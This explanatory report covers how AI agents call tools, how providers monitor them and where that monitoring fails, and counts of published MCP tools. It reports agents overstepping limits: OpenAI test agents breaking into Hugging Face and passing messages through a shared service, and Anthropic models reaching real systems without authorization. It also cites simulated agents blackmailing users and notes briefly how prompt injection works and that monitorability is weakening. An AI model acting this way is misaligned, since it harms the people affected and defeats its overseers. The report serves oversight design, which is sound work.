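# AI agents that act, and whether monitoring by their providers can limit the harm

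## How AI agents act and how providers watch them

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions over several steps. A language model on its own produces only text. A tool is a function that the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a calendar, a database or a bank account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools make changes, such as editing files, sending emails, moving money or steering drones. An agent's tools define its action space, the set of actions it can take. An agent that can only look up appointments has a narrower action space than one that can click and type on a computer, which can attempt a wide range of office work.

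A provider is a company that runs a model and serves it to others, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A deployer is a business or person who builds or runs an agent on a provider's model. Providers forbid harmful uses in their terms and watch for them with automated detectors and human investigators. Whether this can limit the harm that agents do depends first on how an agent acts and how much of its activity reaches the provider.

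### One request, step by step

Suppose a deployer sells an office assistant, and a user asks it to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at ten and email the guests. The deployer's software sends this message to the provider with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description of what it does, and a schema that sets out the details a call must contain. Anthropic's programming tutorial *Build a tool-using agent* uses a calendar tool as its worked example. The tool's schema requires a title, a start and an end, and has optional fields for the guests' addresses and for a repeating series.

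The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names one of the tools and fills in the details. At this point nothing has happened to the calendar. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own; other software has to carry out the operation and return the result. For the budget meeting, the exchange might go like this:

1. The model writes a call to the calendar search tool. The deployer's software runs the search and returns the meeting's time and the addresses of four guests.
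2. The model writes a call to the calendar editing tool, with the new time. The software changes the entry and returns a confirmation.
3. The model writes a call to the email tool, with the four addresses and a message. The software sends the emails and returns another confirmation.
4. The model writes an ordinary sentence telling the user that the meeting has moved. This response contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

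After each step, the software sends the provider the whole conversation so far plus the newest result, so three successive tool calls take four requests. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the company's models and adds that a single response may contain several calls.

According to Anthropic, most tool traffic goes to tools that deployers define and run themselves. Anthropic runs a few others on its own servers, including web search and a workspace for running code, and usually returns the result to the model before the deployer receives anything. A provider can therefore stop its own search tool in the middle of a task, but it can block a call to a deployer's email tool only before the call leaves its servers.

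### What changes when a model acts

A chatbot that drafts an email leaves a person to read and send it. In the loop above, an action takes effect as soon as the software runs the call, and nobody has to review or approve it first. A deployer can still require a person's approval. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) advised developers to add a confirmation step before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something. Stein points out that how often an agent stops for approval depends on its configuration, so the same coding agent can pause for permission or complete many steps from one instruction.

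Some effects are also hard to undo. The user can move the meeting back, but the guests have already read the email. Stein cites agents in commercial use that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency can cause immediate and irreversible losses. An agent with only reasoning tools could still deceive its user, but it could not do this kind of damage itself.

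The harm may also lie in a series of steps, none of which looks wrong. An agent can send a confidential document out of the company by opening a file, looking up an address and sending an email, all of which are routine in an office. Stein distinguishes actions that are harmful individually from those that are harmful only in combination. A detector that examines one call at a time is unlikely to notice the second kind.

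### How tools arrived

The tools came in stages, and the early ones were deliberately limited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023) announced connections to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart for a small group of users. OpenAI's browsing plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter had no internet access. Function calling followed on 13 June 2023 and let developers describe their own functions to the model, so that a request to email someone could become a call to an email tool. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (22 October 2024) opened a public test of a model that looks at a screen, moves the cursor, clicks and types. Early customers were already trying it on tasks of dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) announced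 MCP, an open standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents, so that developers don't have to write a separate connection for every data source. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (23 January 2025) presented an agent that fills in forms and orders groceries in its own browser, the kind of transaction that the 2023 browsing plugin had excluded. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code, a tool that edits files, runs tests and pushes code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, dates the release to 24 February. Action tools have since grown to account for most of the tool use that Stein measured.

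### From check to response

The request to move the meeting also passes through the provider's monitoring. It first goes through blocking monitoring, which consists of checks that run before or during a response and can stop it. These checks usually use a classifier, a model that labels an exchange or an action as harmful or harmless. A probe is a small classifier that needs little compute and examines a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of the text itself.

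Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run side by side, each detecting a particular type of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without using too much computing power or disrupting harmless work. They would let the meeting request through. If the user had seemed to be preparing spam, Anthropic could have added instructions to steer the model's response or, in a narrow set of cases, stopped the response. For Operator, OpenAI added a separate "monitor model" that watches for suspicious behaviour and can pause the task.

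The provider then stores a record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain the user's prompts, the model's responses and the classifiers' results. Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their exchanges. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker has no record of that use.

Stored records let providers monitor exchanges after they happen. Providers may use the same classifiers for this, since Anthropic (2025) runs some of them on responses before delivery and some afterwards. When a classifier finds something suspicious, it flags the exchange or the account for closer examination. For harm spread over many steps, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together. This can expose an automated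 influence campaign whose individual messages look unremarkable. Investigators also search for cases the classifiers missed by looking for unusual spikes in an account's activity and comparing the company's records with outside reports of threats.

If human reviewers confirm a problem, the provider decides how to respond. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe, recurs or goes unaddressed, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access. Anthropic can issue a warning, close the account, or switch off only computer use for an account that shows signs of misuse.

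Anthropic refers some cases to outside organizations. Between July and December 2024, it reported 421 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. In the same six months it banned 1.1 million accounts, received about 36,000 appeals and reversed some 1,500 bans. These figures are old and cover all use of the company's products, including ordinary chat, so they show the rough scale of enforcement but don't show how much harm by agents it prevented. The reversals also don't give an error rate, because most of the banned users never appealed.

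Only the blocking check could have kept the guests' emails from going out. A ban the following week can prevent the next batch.

### Who can see what

No single party sees the whole task. In the table below, the tool's owner is the company that runs the calendar and email service.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The user's message, the list of tools, each tool call, and each result that the deployer sends back | The tool's code, the calendar itself, and who the user is |
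| Deployer | The user's account, the conversation, and its own software running each tool | What other customers do with the same model |
| Tool's owner | The changes and messages that reach its service, and the account behind them | The conversation that led to them |

Providers see less of what an agent does than it may seem. Anthropic receives a tool's schema and whatever result the deployer returns, and in Anthropic's calendar tutorial that result is an event number and the word "created". If the agent had emailed the wrong Maria, the provider's record would show an address and a confirmation, with no sign of a mistake. The user or Maria would have to notice it.

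A deployer may also have thousands of users behind one account with the provider. Anthropic suggests that deployers assign each user an ID, but lets them decide whether to share it with Anthropic. Without the ID, Anthropic can't pinpoint a violation as precisely.

The tool's owner may not know that an agent changed the calendar, because the change arrives through the deployer's software much as any other would. Labels can help. OpenAI's 2023 browsing plugin sent an identifying name with every page request, and the company published the network addresses it used, so websites could recognise the traffic. MCP can add another party to the chain. OpenAI warns its customers that MCP servers are third-party services, which keep or delete data under their own policies. An investigator reconstructing a single task may need records from all of these companies.

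### Measuring the monitoring

Four terms describe how well monitoring works. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the provider monitors. If agents complete 1,000 tasks and the provider's detectors examine 800, coverage is 80%.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, among the cases it examines. If 10 of those 800 examined tasks are harmful and the detector flags 9, its recall is 90%. This figure excludes the 200 unexamined tasks, so a detector can have high recall while a great deal of harm goes undetected.

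The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags. Eight mistaken flags among the 790 harmless tasks would be a rate of about 1%.

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to respond. If an agent leaks a file on Monday, a classifier flags the exchange that evening, and a reviewer first opens the case on Thursday, the delay is three days, because nobody could act on the flag until someone read it.

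### Misuse and unintended actions

Agents can cause harm through misuse or unintended actions, and OpenAI warned of both when it launched plugins. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. In an unintended action, the agent does something the person did not ask for. The cause may be a mistake or misalignment, which is a tendency of the model to pursue something other than what its users and developers want. Stein cites simulations in which misaligned agents blackmailed their users.

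The assistant in the budget meeting example could cause harm through misuse or by mistake. A fraudster might have it email 5,000 strangers a notice of a changed meeting with a false payment link. A monitor can detect this from the request itself or from the volume of email. Or an honest user might ask to move one meeting, and the agent might cancel the entire weekly series. Because the request is innocent and the tool call is valid, a detector can find this error only by comparing what the user wanted with what the agent did.

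OpenAI has built a detector of this second kind for the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the system reads each completed session, including the tool calls and the model's reasoning, and looks for behaviour inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's security rules. People then review the suspicious cases. Because monitoring starts only after a session ends, it can shorten the detection delay but cannot stop the action.

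Safeguards that work against one sort of harm can be useless against the other. OpenAI says Operator should ask for approval before it sends an email. This gives an honest user the chance to catch an error, but a fraudster will approve the email. A ban removes the fraudster, but banning the user whose meetings were cancelled would fix nothing. Preventing that kind of error requires a better model or a narrower set of tools.

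Prompt injection falls between the two. In this attack, an outsider places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the agent follows them. Stein counts it as misuse because somebody intends the harm. But the account holder has done nothing wrong, and the provider again sees an agent doing something its user never requested.

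## What monitoring must achieve to prevent harm

Monitoring prevents a harmful action only if the provider examines the activity, recognises the harm and responds in time. A fraudster's 5,000 emails will go out if no detector runs on the account, if the detector labels the request harmless, or if it flags the request but nobody looks until the next day. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that researchers still understand little about how well many monitoring techniques work.

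### The arithmetic of prevention

Coverage and recall measure the first two conditions. The third is the chance that the provider responds in time once a detector has flagged a case. Suppose that coverage is 0.9, recall is 0.8 and the chance of a timely response is 0.5. The share of harm prevented is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful attempts, detectors examine 90 and flag 72, and the provider stops 36. The other 64 succeed: 10 that the detectors didn't examine, 18 that they examined but missed, and 36 that they flagged too late.

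Each figure is conditional on the one before, so multiplying figures from different settings is not valid. Coverage here is the share of harmful attempts that detectors examine, which may differ from the share of all traffic they examine. If a provider examines 90% of its traffic but half of the harmful attempts pass through the other 10%, coverage is 0.5, and prevention falls from 36% to 20%. Recall must likewise describe the kind of harmful activity the detector examines in use. A score from a test full of bluntly worded requests may be too high.

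The product can never exceed its smallest factor. In the example, perfect coverage would raise prevention to 40% and a classifier with perfect recall would raise it to 45%, while an instant response to every flag would double it to 72%.

Coverage can fail simply because the monitoring is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes exchanges on which the company's classifiers never ran, so their accuracy made no difference. Responses can fail even when somebody has noticed the problem. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Weeks earlier, security staff had noticed the agents using a shared service as a message board and had advised that the test could continue. The people who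 led a later security response did not know about the message board. Singh concludes that a warning has to reach someone with the authority to stop the work, and that the safety team should be able to refuse a restart.

### When harmful attempts grow

Harm can increase even when monitoring prevents a larger share of harmful attempts, if the number of attempts grows enough. If there are *N* harmful attempts and monitoring prevents a share *p*, then *N* × (1 − *p*) succeed. With 100 attempts and 36% prevention, 64 succeed. If the provider then improves prevention to 50% but attempts double to 200, the number that succeed rises to 100.

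Each time the number of attempts doubles, the provider would have to halve the share that gets through to keep the number that succeed at 64. After the first doubling, it would have to prevent 68% of attempts, which would take something like 0.95 coverage, 0.9 recall and a 0.8 chance of responding in time. After the second, it would have to prevent 84%.

The number of attempts that the provider stops is a poor measure of how well monitoring limits harm. In the example, this number rises from 36 to 100, but the harm rises too. Real enforcement counts are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. More misuse, more customers, better detectors or a stricter policy could each explain part of this nearly eightfold rise.

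The formula also counts all harms equally. A provider that stops 99 spam messages and misses the deletion of one hospital database has prevented 99% of attempts but perhaps very little of the damage.

### What late detection can still do

A response that comes too late to protect one victim may still protect later ones. Suppose that a fraudster sends one batch of emails a day, and that each batch has a one-in-five chance of leading to a ban before the next day. Each ban comes too late to stop the batch that triggered it, but on average the fraudster sends only about five batches before being banned, instead of 30 in a month. A fraudster who can easily open a new account will send more. A later ban also can't prevent the harm from a single irreversible act, such as wiping a database.

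Discovering a harmful action after it has happened can also limit the damage. A company that learns of a leak can change its passwords and warn its customers, and a bank may be able to stop a payment if it hears about it within hours. The provider can alert victims only if it can identify them, and its records may hold no more than an email address.

Cases found late also help improve detectors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation just after responding. Anthropic has used it to uncover large-scale misuse that other methods missed and to improve its other classifiers. A 2025 Anthropic safeguards report lists "rapid response" to newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) alongside real-time classifiers. In the running example, if such cases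 helped raise recall from 0.8 to 0.9, prevention would rise from 36% to 40.5%.

Monitoring can deter harm, because a person who expects to get caught may not try to cause it. For deterrence, it matters little whether the penalty comes in a minute or a month. The size of the penalty matters more. Losing an account is a small penalty for someone with ten others, but a company whose product runs on the provider's model could lose its business. Deterrence is hard to measure because people who are deterred leave no record of an attempt. It also has no effect on an agent's own mistakes.

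### The case that monitoring can keep pace

Providers build their monitors on the same models they need to watch, so the monitors should improve as the models do. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for self-assessment, where the model that held the conversation also judges it, so a more capable model judges better. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

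Other kinds of monitoring have also become cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on suspicious traffic. If monitoring adds a small, fixed percentage to the cost of each request, customers who run more agents also pay for the additional monitoring.

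A large provider can also see patterns that no single customer could. Fifty customers might each notice one strange email, or none, while the provider could find the same payment link in all fifty accounts. To do this, the provider has to keep records, which some customers don't allow. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system in public testing that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

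### The case that it cannot

Srikumar and Nguyen are much less optimistic overall. Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies and universities, and Nguyen is at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They argue that businesses are deploying agents faster than anyone is building the systems to monitor them, and they cite a rise in the share of action tools from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In their view, regulators are assuming mature monitoring that does not yet exist.

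The main example is a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and other companies hold much of the information and do not share it. Detectors that run while the agents work need additional computing power, and somebody must then review what the detectors flag. If an agent has turned down a client, the reviewer must decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

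The article is mainly about deployers, but providers face similar problems. Its figures suggest that computing power may be the easiest to deal with. Missing records are harder because providers cannot fix them alone. The Partnership on AI has found that today's agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, do not consistently produce the records businesses need for monitoring.

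Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching monitoring to risk, so that an agent that runs compliance checks on loans is watched closely and one that summarises meetings much less. They also want an industry-wide format for agents' records, with privacy protections built in from the start. They cite network security as a precedent, where engineers learned to log a sample of traffic, such as one data packet in 1,000.

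Sampling is much better at catching repeated harm than a single harmful act. If a provider examined a random one in 1,000 actions, it would have a 99% chance of examining at least one of the fraudster's 5,000 emails, but only a 0.1% chance of examining the one command that deletes a database. A provider that samples to save money therefore still has to examine every action that nobody can undo.

The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, of which Srikumar is also an author, offers a way to decide where close monitoring is worth the money. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. The need for such monitoring grows with the stakes of an action, the difficulty of reversing it, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets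 it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The office assistant is a mixed case because the framework lists scheduling as low-stakes but sending messages as irreversible, so a deployer might monitor the email tool closely and the calendar tool lightly.

Real-time detection must also keep up with fast agents. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 120 actions in the ten minutes a person might need to open and understand an alert. An automatic halt removes this delay, but every false alarm interrupts an honest customer. A provider will probably require stronger evidence to halt an agent than to send a case to a reviewer, and the stricter threshold lowers recall.

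More capable models may also become harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitoring may therefore not improve automatically as models do, because even a better detector may have less evidence to work with.

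Finally, users can leave a provider that monitors them. If 40 of 100 would-be fraudsters switch to open-weight models on their own computers, a provider that stops half of the remaining 60 stops only 30% of the total, though its own statistics will still show 50%. Other companies may see some of the activity that the provider no longer can. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes identifiers that tell a bank or website when it is dealing with an agent, but a fraudster has little reason to attach one.

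### The limits of human review

Much of the optimistic case concerns coverage and recall, which software can raise, but many responses still depend on people, whose capacity grows slowly. Suppose that agents complete a million harmless tasks a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 10,000 false alarms would occupy about 104 reviewers for a full eight-hour day. If the number of tasks doubles, the provider needs twice as many reviewers or half the false-positive rate. Appeals add to the work. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, about 2,200 a day, and reversed 42,000 bans.

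Analysts in security operations centres already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for burnout among staff there. More staff would not necessarily solve the problem. Singh points out that, unless someone is responsible for judging the whole, each reviewer may understand one task but miss how a discovery in that task shaped what agents did in another.

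Deployers who ask their users to approve each action face a similar limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. The paper also applies to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents, for example, tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

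Much of this evidence comes from users of AI systems, not from providers' investigators. Investigators have no task of their own to finish and concentrate on suspicious cases, so they may keep their skills longer, though long queues can tire them too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

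*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If it asks for approval of only the 20 that look riskiest, and eight of those are harmful, an attentive user might reject seven of the eight. If it asks about all 200, the same user may start approving requests without reading them and reject only four of the ten harmful ones. The best number of requests is therefore less than the total number of actions, and it depends on how quickly the user tires.

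Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating reviewers, and having them practice to keep their skills fresh. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, similarly argues that people can oversee agents only if builders design ways for them to do so. These measures slow the work down, which reduces the benefit of using an agent.

### Limiting what agents may do

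The main alternative to monitoring is to restrict what the agent can do. A deployer can withhold or narrow its tools, require approval for certain actions, and make actions easier to undo. The office assistant might be allowed to change single meetings but not a whole series, to email only colleagues, and to hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures* argues for strict authorization of every agent and MCP server, so that a failure stays small even if nobody detects it immediately.

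Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints work only for failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring exists for the rest. This is only partly right, because a bank can cap an agent's payments at $200 simply because larger ones would be unacceptable, without predicting whether a mistake, a prompt injection or a misaligned model will cause the next bad payment. But the cap will not stop a hundred bad payments of $150 unless the bank has also thought to limit the total.

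Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to containment and monitoring in response.

Each approach has its own price and its own blind spots:

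| Approach | Main costs | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Computing power, storage, reviewers' time, loss of privacy, false alarms | Activity that it does not cover, does not recognise or catches too late |
| Narrow permissions | Lost usefulness: an assistant that can email only colleagues cannot invite a client | Harm done with permitted tools |
| Approvals | Delay and the user's attention | Whatever a tired, deceived or malicious user accepts |
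| Reversible actions | Extra engineering and waiting time | Leaks, and payments that the recipient has already spent |

Because each approach misses different things, supporters of one usually want the others too. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* lists approval requirements and limits on the actions an agent can take alongside automatic monitoring. The Partnership on AI wants controls before an action, during it and across several steps, arguing that no single control will catch everything.

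The approaches can help each other, as the earlier arithmetic shows. If a ten-minute hold on outgoing emails raised the chance of a timely response from 0.5 to 0.8, prevention would rise from 36% to about 58% with the same detector. Permissions reduce the number of harmful attempts that monitoring must handle. If attempts doubled to 200 but tighter permissions made half of them impossible, 100 would remain. Monitoring that still prevented 36% of those would let 64 through, the same number as before the doubling.

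That result assumes that the remaining attempts are no harder to detect than the ones the permissions removed, and that somebody sets the permissions in good faith. A careful deployer will restrict an agent to protect itself from the agent's mistakes, but a fraudster will let it do anything. Then only the provider or the tool's owner can impose a limit, as Anthropic does when it switches off computer use for an account that its monitoring has flagged.

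## Counts of published tools

Srikumar and Nguyen based their argument that agents are spreading faster than monitoring partly on the rise in the share of action tools from 27% to 65%. These figures come from Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who catalogued 177,436 MCP tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The catalogue is good evidence of what agents can now do, but weaker evidence of what they actually do, which is what a provider has to monitor.

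### Collecting and sorting the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects with the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, documentation or tags, and added entries from Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard anything that was not an MCP server. That left 19,388 servers, with about nine tools each.

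The same model then labelled each tool's direct effect as perception, reasoning or action. It also labelled each tool as narrow-purpose if it works with a particular service or database, or general-purpose if it gives an agent access to an open environment such as the web or a whole computer. A tool that searches the web through DuckDuckGo is a general-purpose perception tool. Coinbase's tool for sending cryptocurrency is a narrow-purpose action tool, because it changes something but works with only one service. Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run commands and edit files on the user's computer, offers general-purpose action tools.

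To rate the stakes, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to one of 12 broad fields of work, then to one of 400 clusters within those fields, and then to one of 18,796 tasks. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O*NET has surveyed workers on how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein treated occupations that scored under 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes, and those above 75 as high-stakes.

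Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the registries from which programmers usually install JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match download figures to 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, a fifth of the servers and about a quarter of the tools, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it.

### What grew

| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
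|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same share for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
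| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Most published tools still don't change anything. Perception tools make up 51% of the catalogue and action tools 36%, but developers download action tools much more often. The growth in action tools came at first mainly from tools for particular programs, and later from tools that control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing.

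These general-purpose tools matter for monitoring because they put few limits on what an agent can attempt. Stein found that tools that let agents act made up 94% of general-purpose downloads, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. Agents therefore seem to act mostly through the tools that constrain them least.

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. About half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5% from China. The geographical figures cover only PyPI, whose users are mostly Western. An installation on a rented cloud machine may also show the data centre's location instead of the person's.

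AI agents also help build the tools. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its first month on GitHub contained a credit line from a coding agent, a settings file for one, a contribution from a known bot account, or a mention of such an agent by name. Claude Code was the main agent in 69% of these cases. The method misses help that leaves no trace. Stein also ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85, of which the GitHub traces had identified only 24. The two methods measure different things, since a programmer can write the code alone and ask a chatbot for the documentation.

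The rise from 6% to 62% suggests that the supply of new tools now depends less on programmers' time. The figure includes servers that a person designed and an agent helped to write, so the rise doesn't show that agents are giving themselves new abilities. Some of the rise may come from coding agents labelling their contributions more consistently than in early 2025.

### Why most action tools rate as medium-stakes

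Most action tools support occupations such as computer systems administration, which fall in the middle of the O*NET scale. The rating comes from the occupation, so it is a poor measure of the worst thing a tool could do. A tool for editing files gets the same rating whether an agent uses it on a shopping list or a hospital's patient records. Agents that wiped live databases used the ability to run code and modify data, which is routine in software work.

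The ratings can also exaggerate how consequential a tool is, because Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations usually support the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A few tools do manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones, and private systems may contain others that a public catalogue would miss.

Finance is an exception, with more action tools than its stakes would predict. But an occupation's stakes score is a weak predictor, explaining only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools it has. Stein calls the absolute scores imprecise and suggests that future studies classify actions by duration, reversibility and other properties. Such a classification would be more useful to a provider deciding which actions to check individually.

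### From downloads to actions

A download records an installation, but not how often an agent calls the tool afterwards. Stein's description of Desktop Commander lists four tools, one that reads files and three that run commands, write files or stop programs. Each installation therefore counts as three uses of action tools and one of a perception tool. If 1,000 people installed the server and their agents only read files, the method would record 75% action when the true figure was zero. If an agent instead ran 500 commands, the method would still record one use of the command tool for that installation.

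The downloads are also highly concentrated, with 13 servers accounting for 79% on NPM and another 13 accounting for 43% on PyPI. A surge in the popularity of a few browser tools could therefore produce much of the shift toward action without any change in how most agents work. The similar rise among registered companies' tools, from 21% to 71%, only partly confirms the shift. Those companies' servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the full data, so the two trends are largely based on the same downloads.

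The share of action tools is also a poor guide to volume. Total downloads grew about 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. The share of action tools rose from 27% to 65%, a factor of 2.4, so most of the growth in their downloads comes from the growth of MCP as a whole. Downloads of perception and reasoning tools rose too, roughly 80-fold. A provider that checks every action has to plan for the total number of actions, which could increase even if the share fell.

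The 175-fold growth in downloads also does not measure growth in agents' activity. MCP was two months old in January 2025, and developers had been connecting models to tools in other ways since 2023. Some of the downloads will have replaced older connections that no registry counted.

Many tools never appear in the data, because a company has no reason to publish one that works only with its own stock database. NPM and PyPI figures also omit servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections that people switch on in a chatbot's settings. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The share of IT tools was about 80% on Smithery, which records some use of remote servers, compared with 90% of NPM and PyPI downloads.

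Errors in the labels are less worrying for the main result. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it on perception, reasoning or action 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) Suppose that every disagreement was the model's mistake, and that it mislabelled 19% of action tools and 19% of the rest. A true share *p* would then appear in the results as:

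0.81*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*) = 0.19 + 0.62*p*

Corrected for these errors, the reported rise from 27% to 65% would be a true rise from about 13% to 74%. Random errors of this kind would make a real trend look smaller but would not create one. However, they average out only over many tools, and a wrong label on one of the 13 dominant servers could noticeably change the total.

The distinction between narrow and general-purpose tools is less reliable. Human labellers agreed with the model on 72% of servers, with a kappa of only 0.3, and the reported increase is nine percentage points. The dates introduce another error because Stein read the documentation of older servers in October 2025 but dated their tools to the server's creation. An action tool that a developer added in the summer of 2025 might therefore count as existing in 2024, which would make the early share of action tools too high and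 the rise too small.

An online summary of the study by Stein gives the starting figure as 24% instead of 27%. This small difference doesn't affect the overall finding, and the direction of the change seems fairly secure. The size of the change is much less certain, because it depends heavily on a few popular packages and a crude way of assigning downloads.

### Later counts

Researchers have since built much larger catalogues. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from servers on 17 marketplaces. This is 7.5 times as many as Stein had, partly because they drew on many more marketplaces, found tools by analysing source code instead of documentation, and included projects without any stars. The ratio is therefore not a measure of how much the number of tools grew in the months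 between the two studies.

Tang and colleagues also put only 15% of tools under software development, against Stein's 67% for software and IT. Much of the gap probably arises because Tang and colleagues have separate headings for infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence, and many tools under those headings would count as IT work in Stein's scheme. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how much of agents' work is programming, particularly since Tang and colleagues did not weight their tools by downloads.

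Other researchers have looked for servers that are running. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study, used four scans in July 2026 to confirm about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet. The count fell by 41.6% within 72 hours between the last two scans. The total is a cautious minimum, since a broader snapshot that May estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses, and neither figure covers servers on people's own computers. The confirmed total is far below the more than 100,000 servers published, but a published server is not necessarily kept online.

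*MCP-Eco* (2026) comes closer to measuring use than download counts do, because it links servers to the software projects whose settings files name them. Developers who list an email server in a project's settings presumably intend to use it, which a download alone does not show. But *MCP-Eco* cautions that configuring a connection is not the same as using it while a program runs. Only records of tool calls, such as the sample Anthropic has taken of its customers' calls, can show what agents did.

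### Tools that move money

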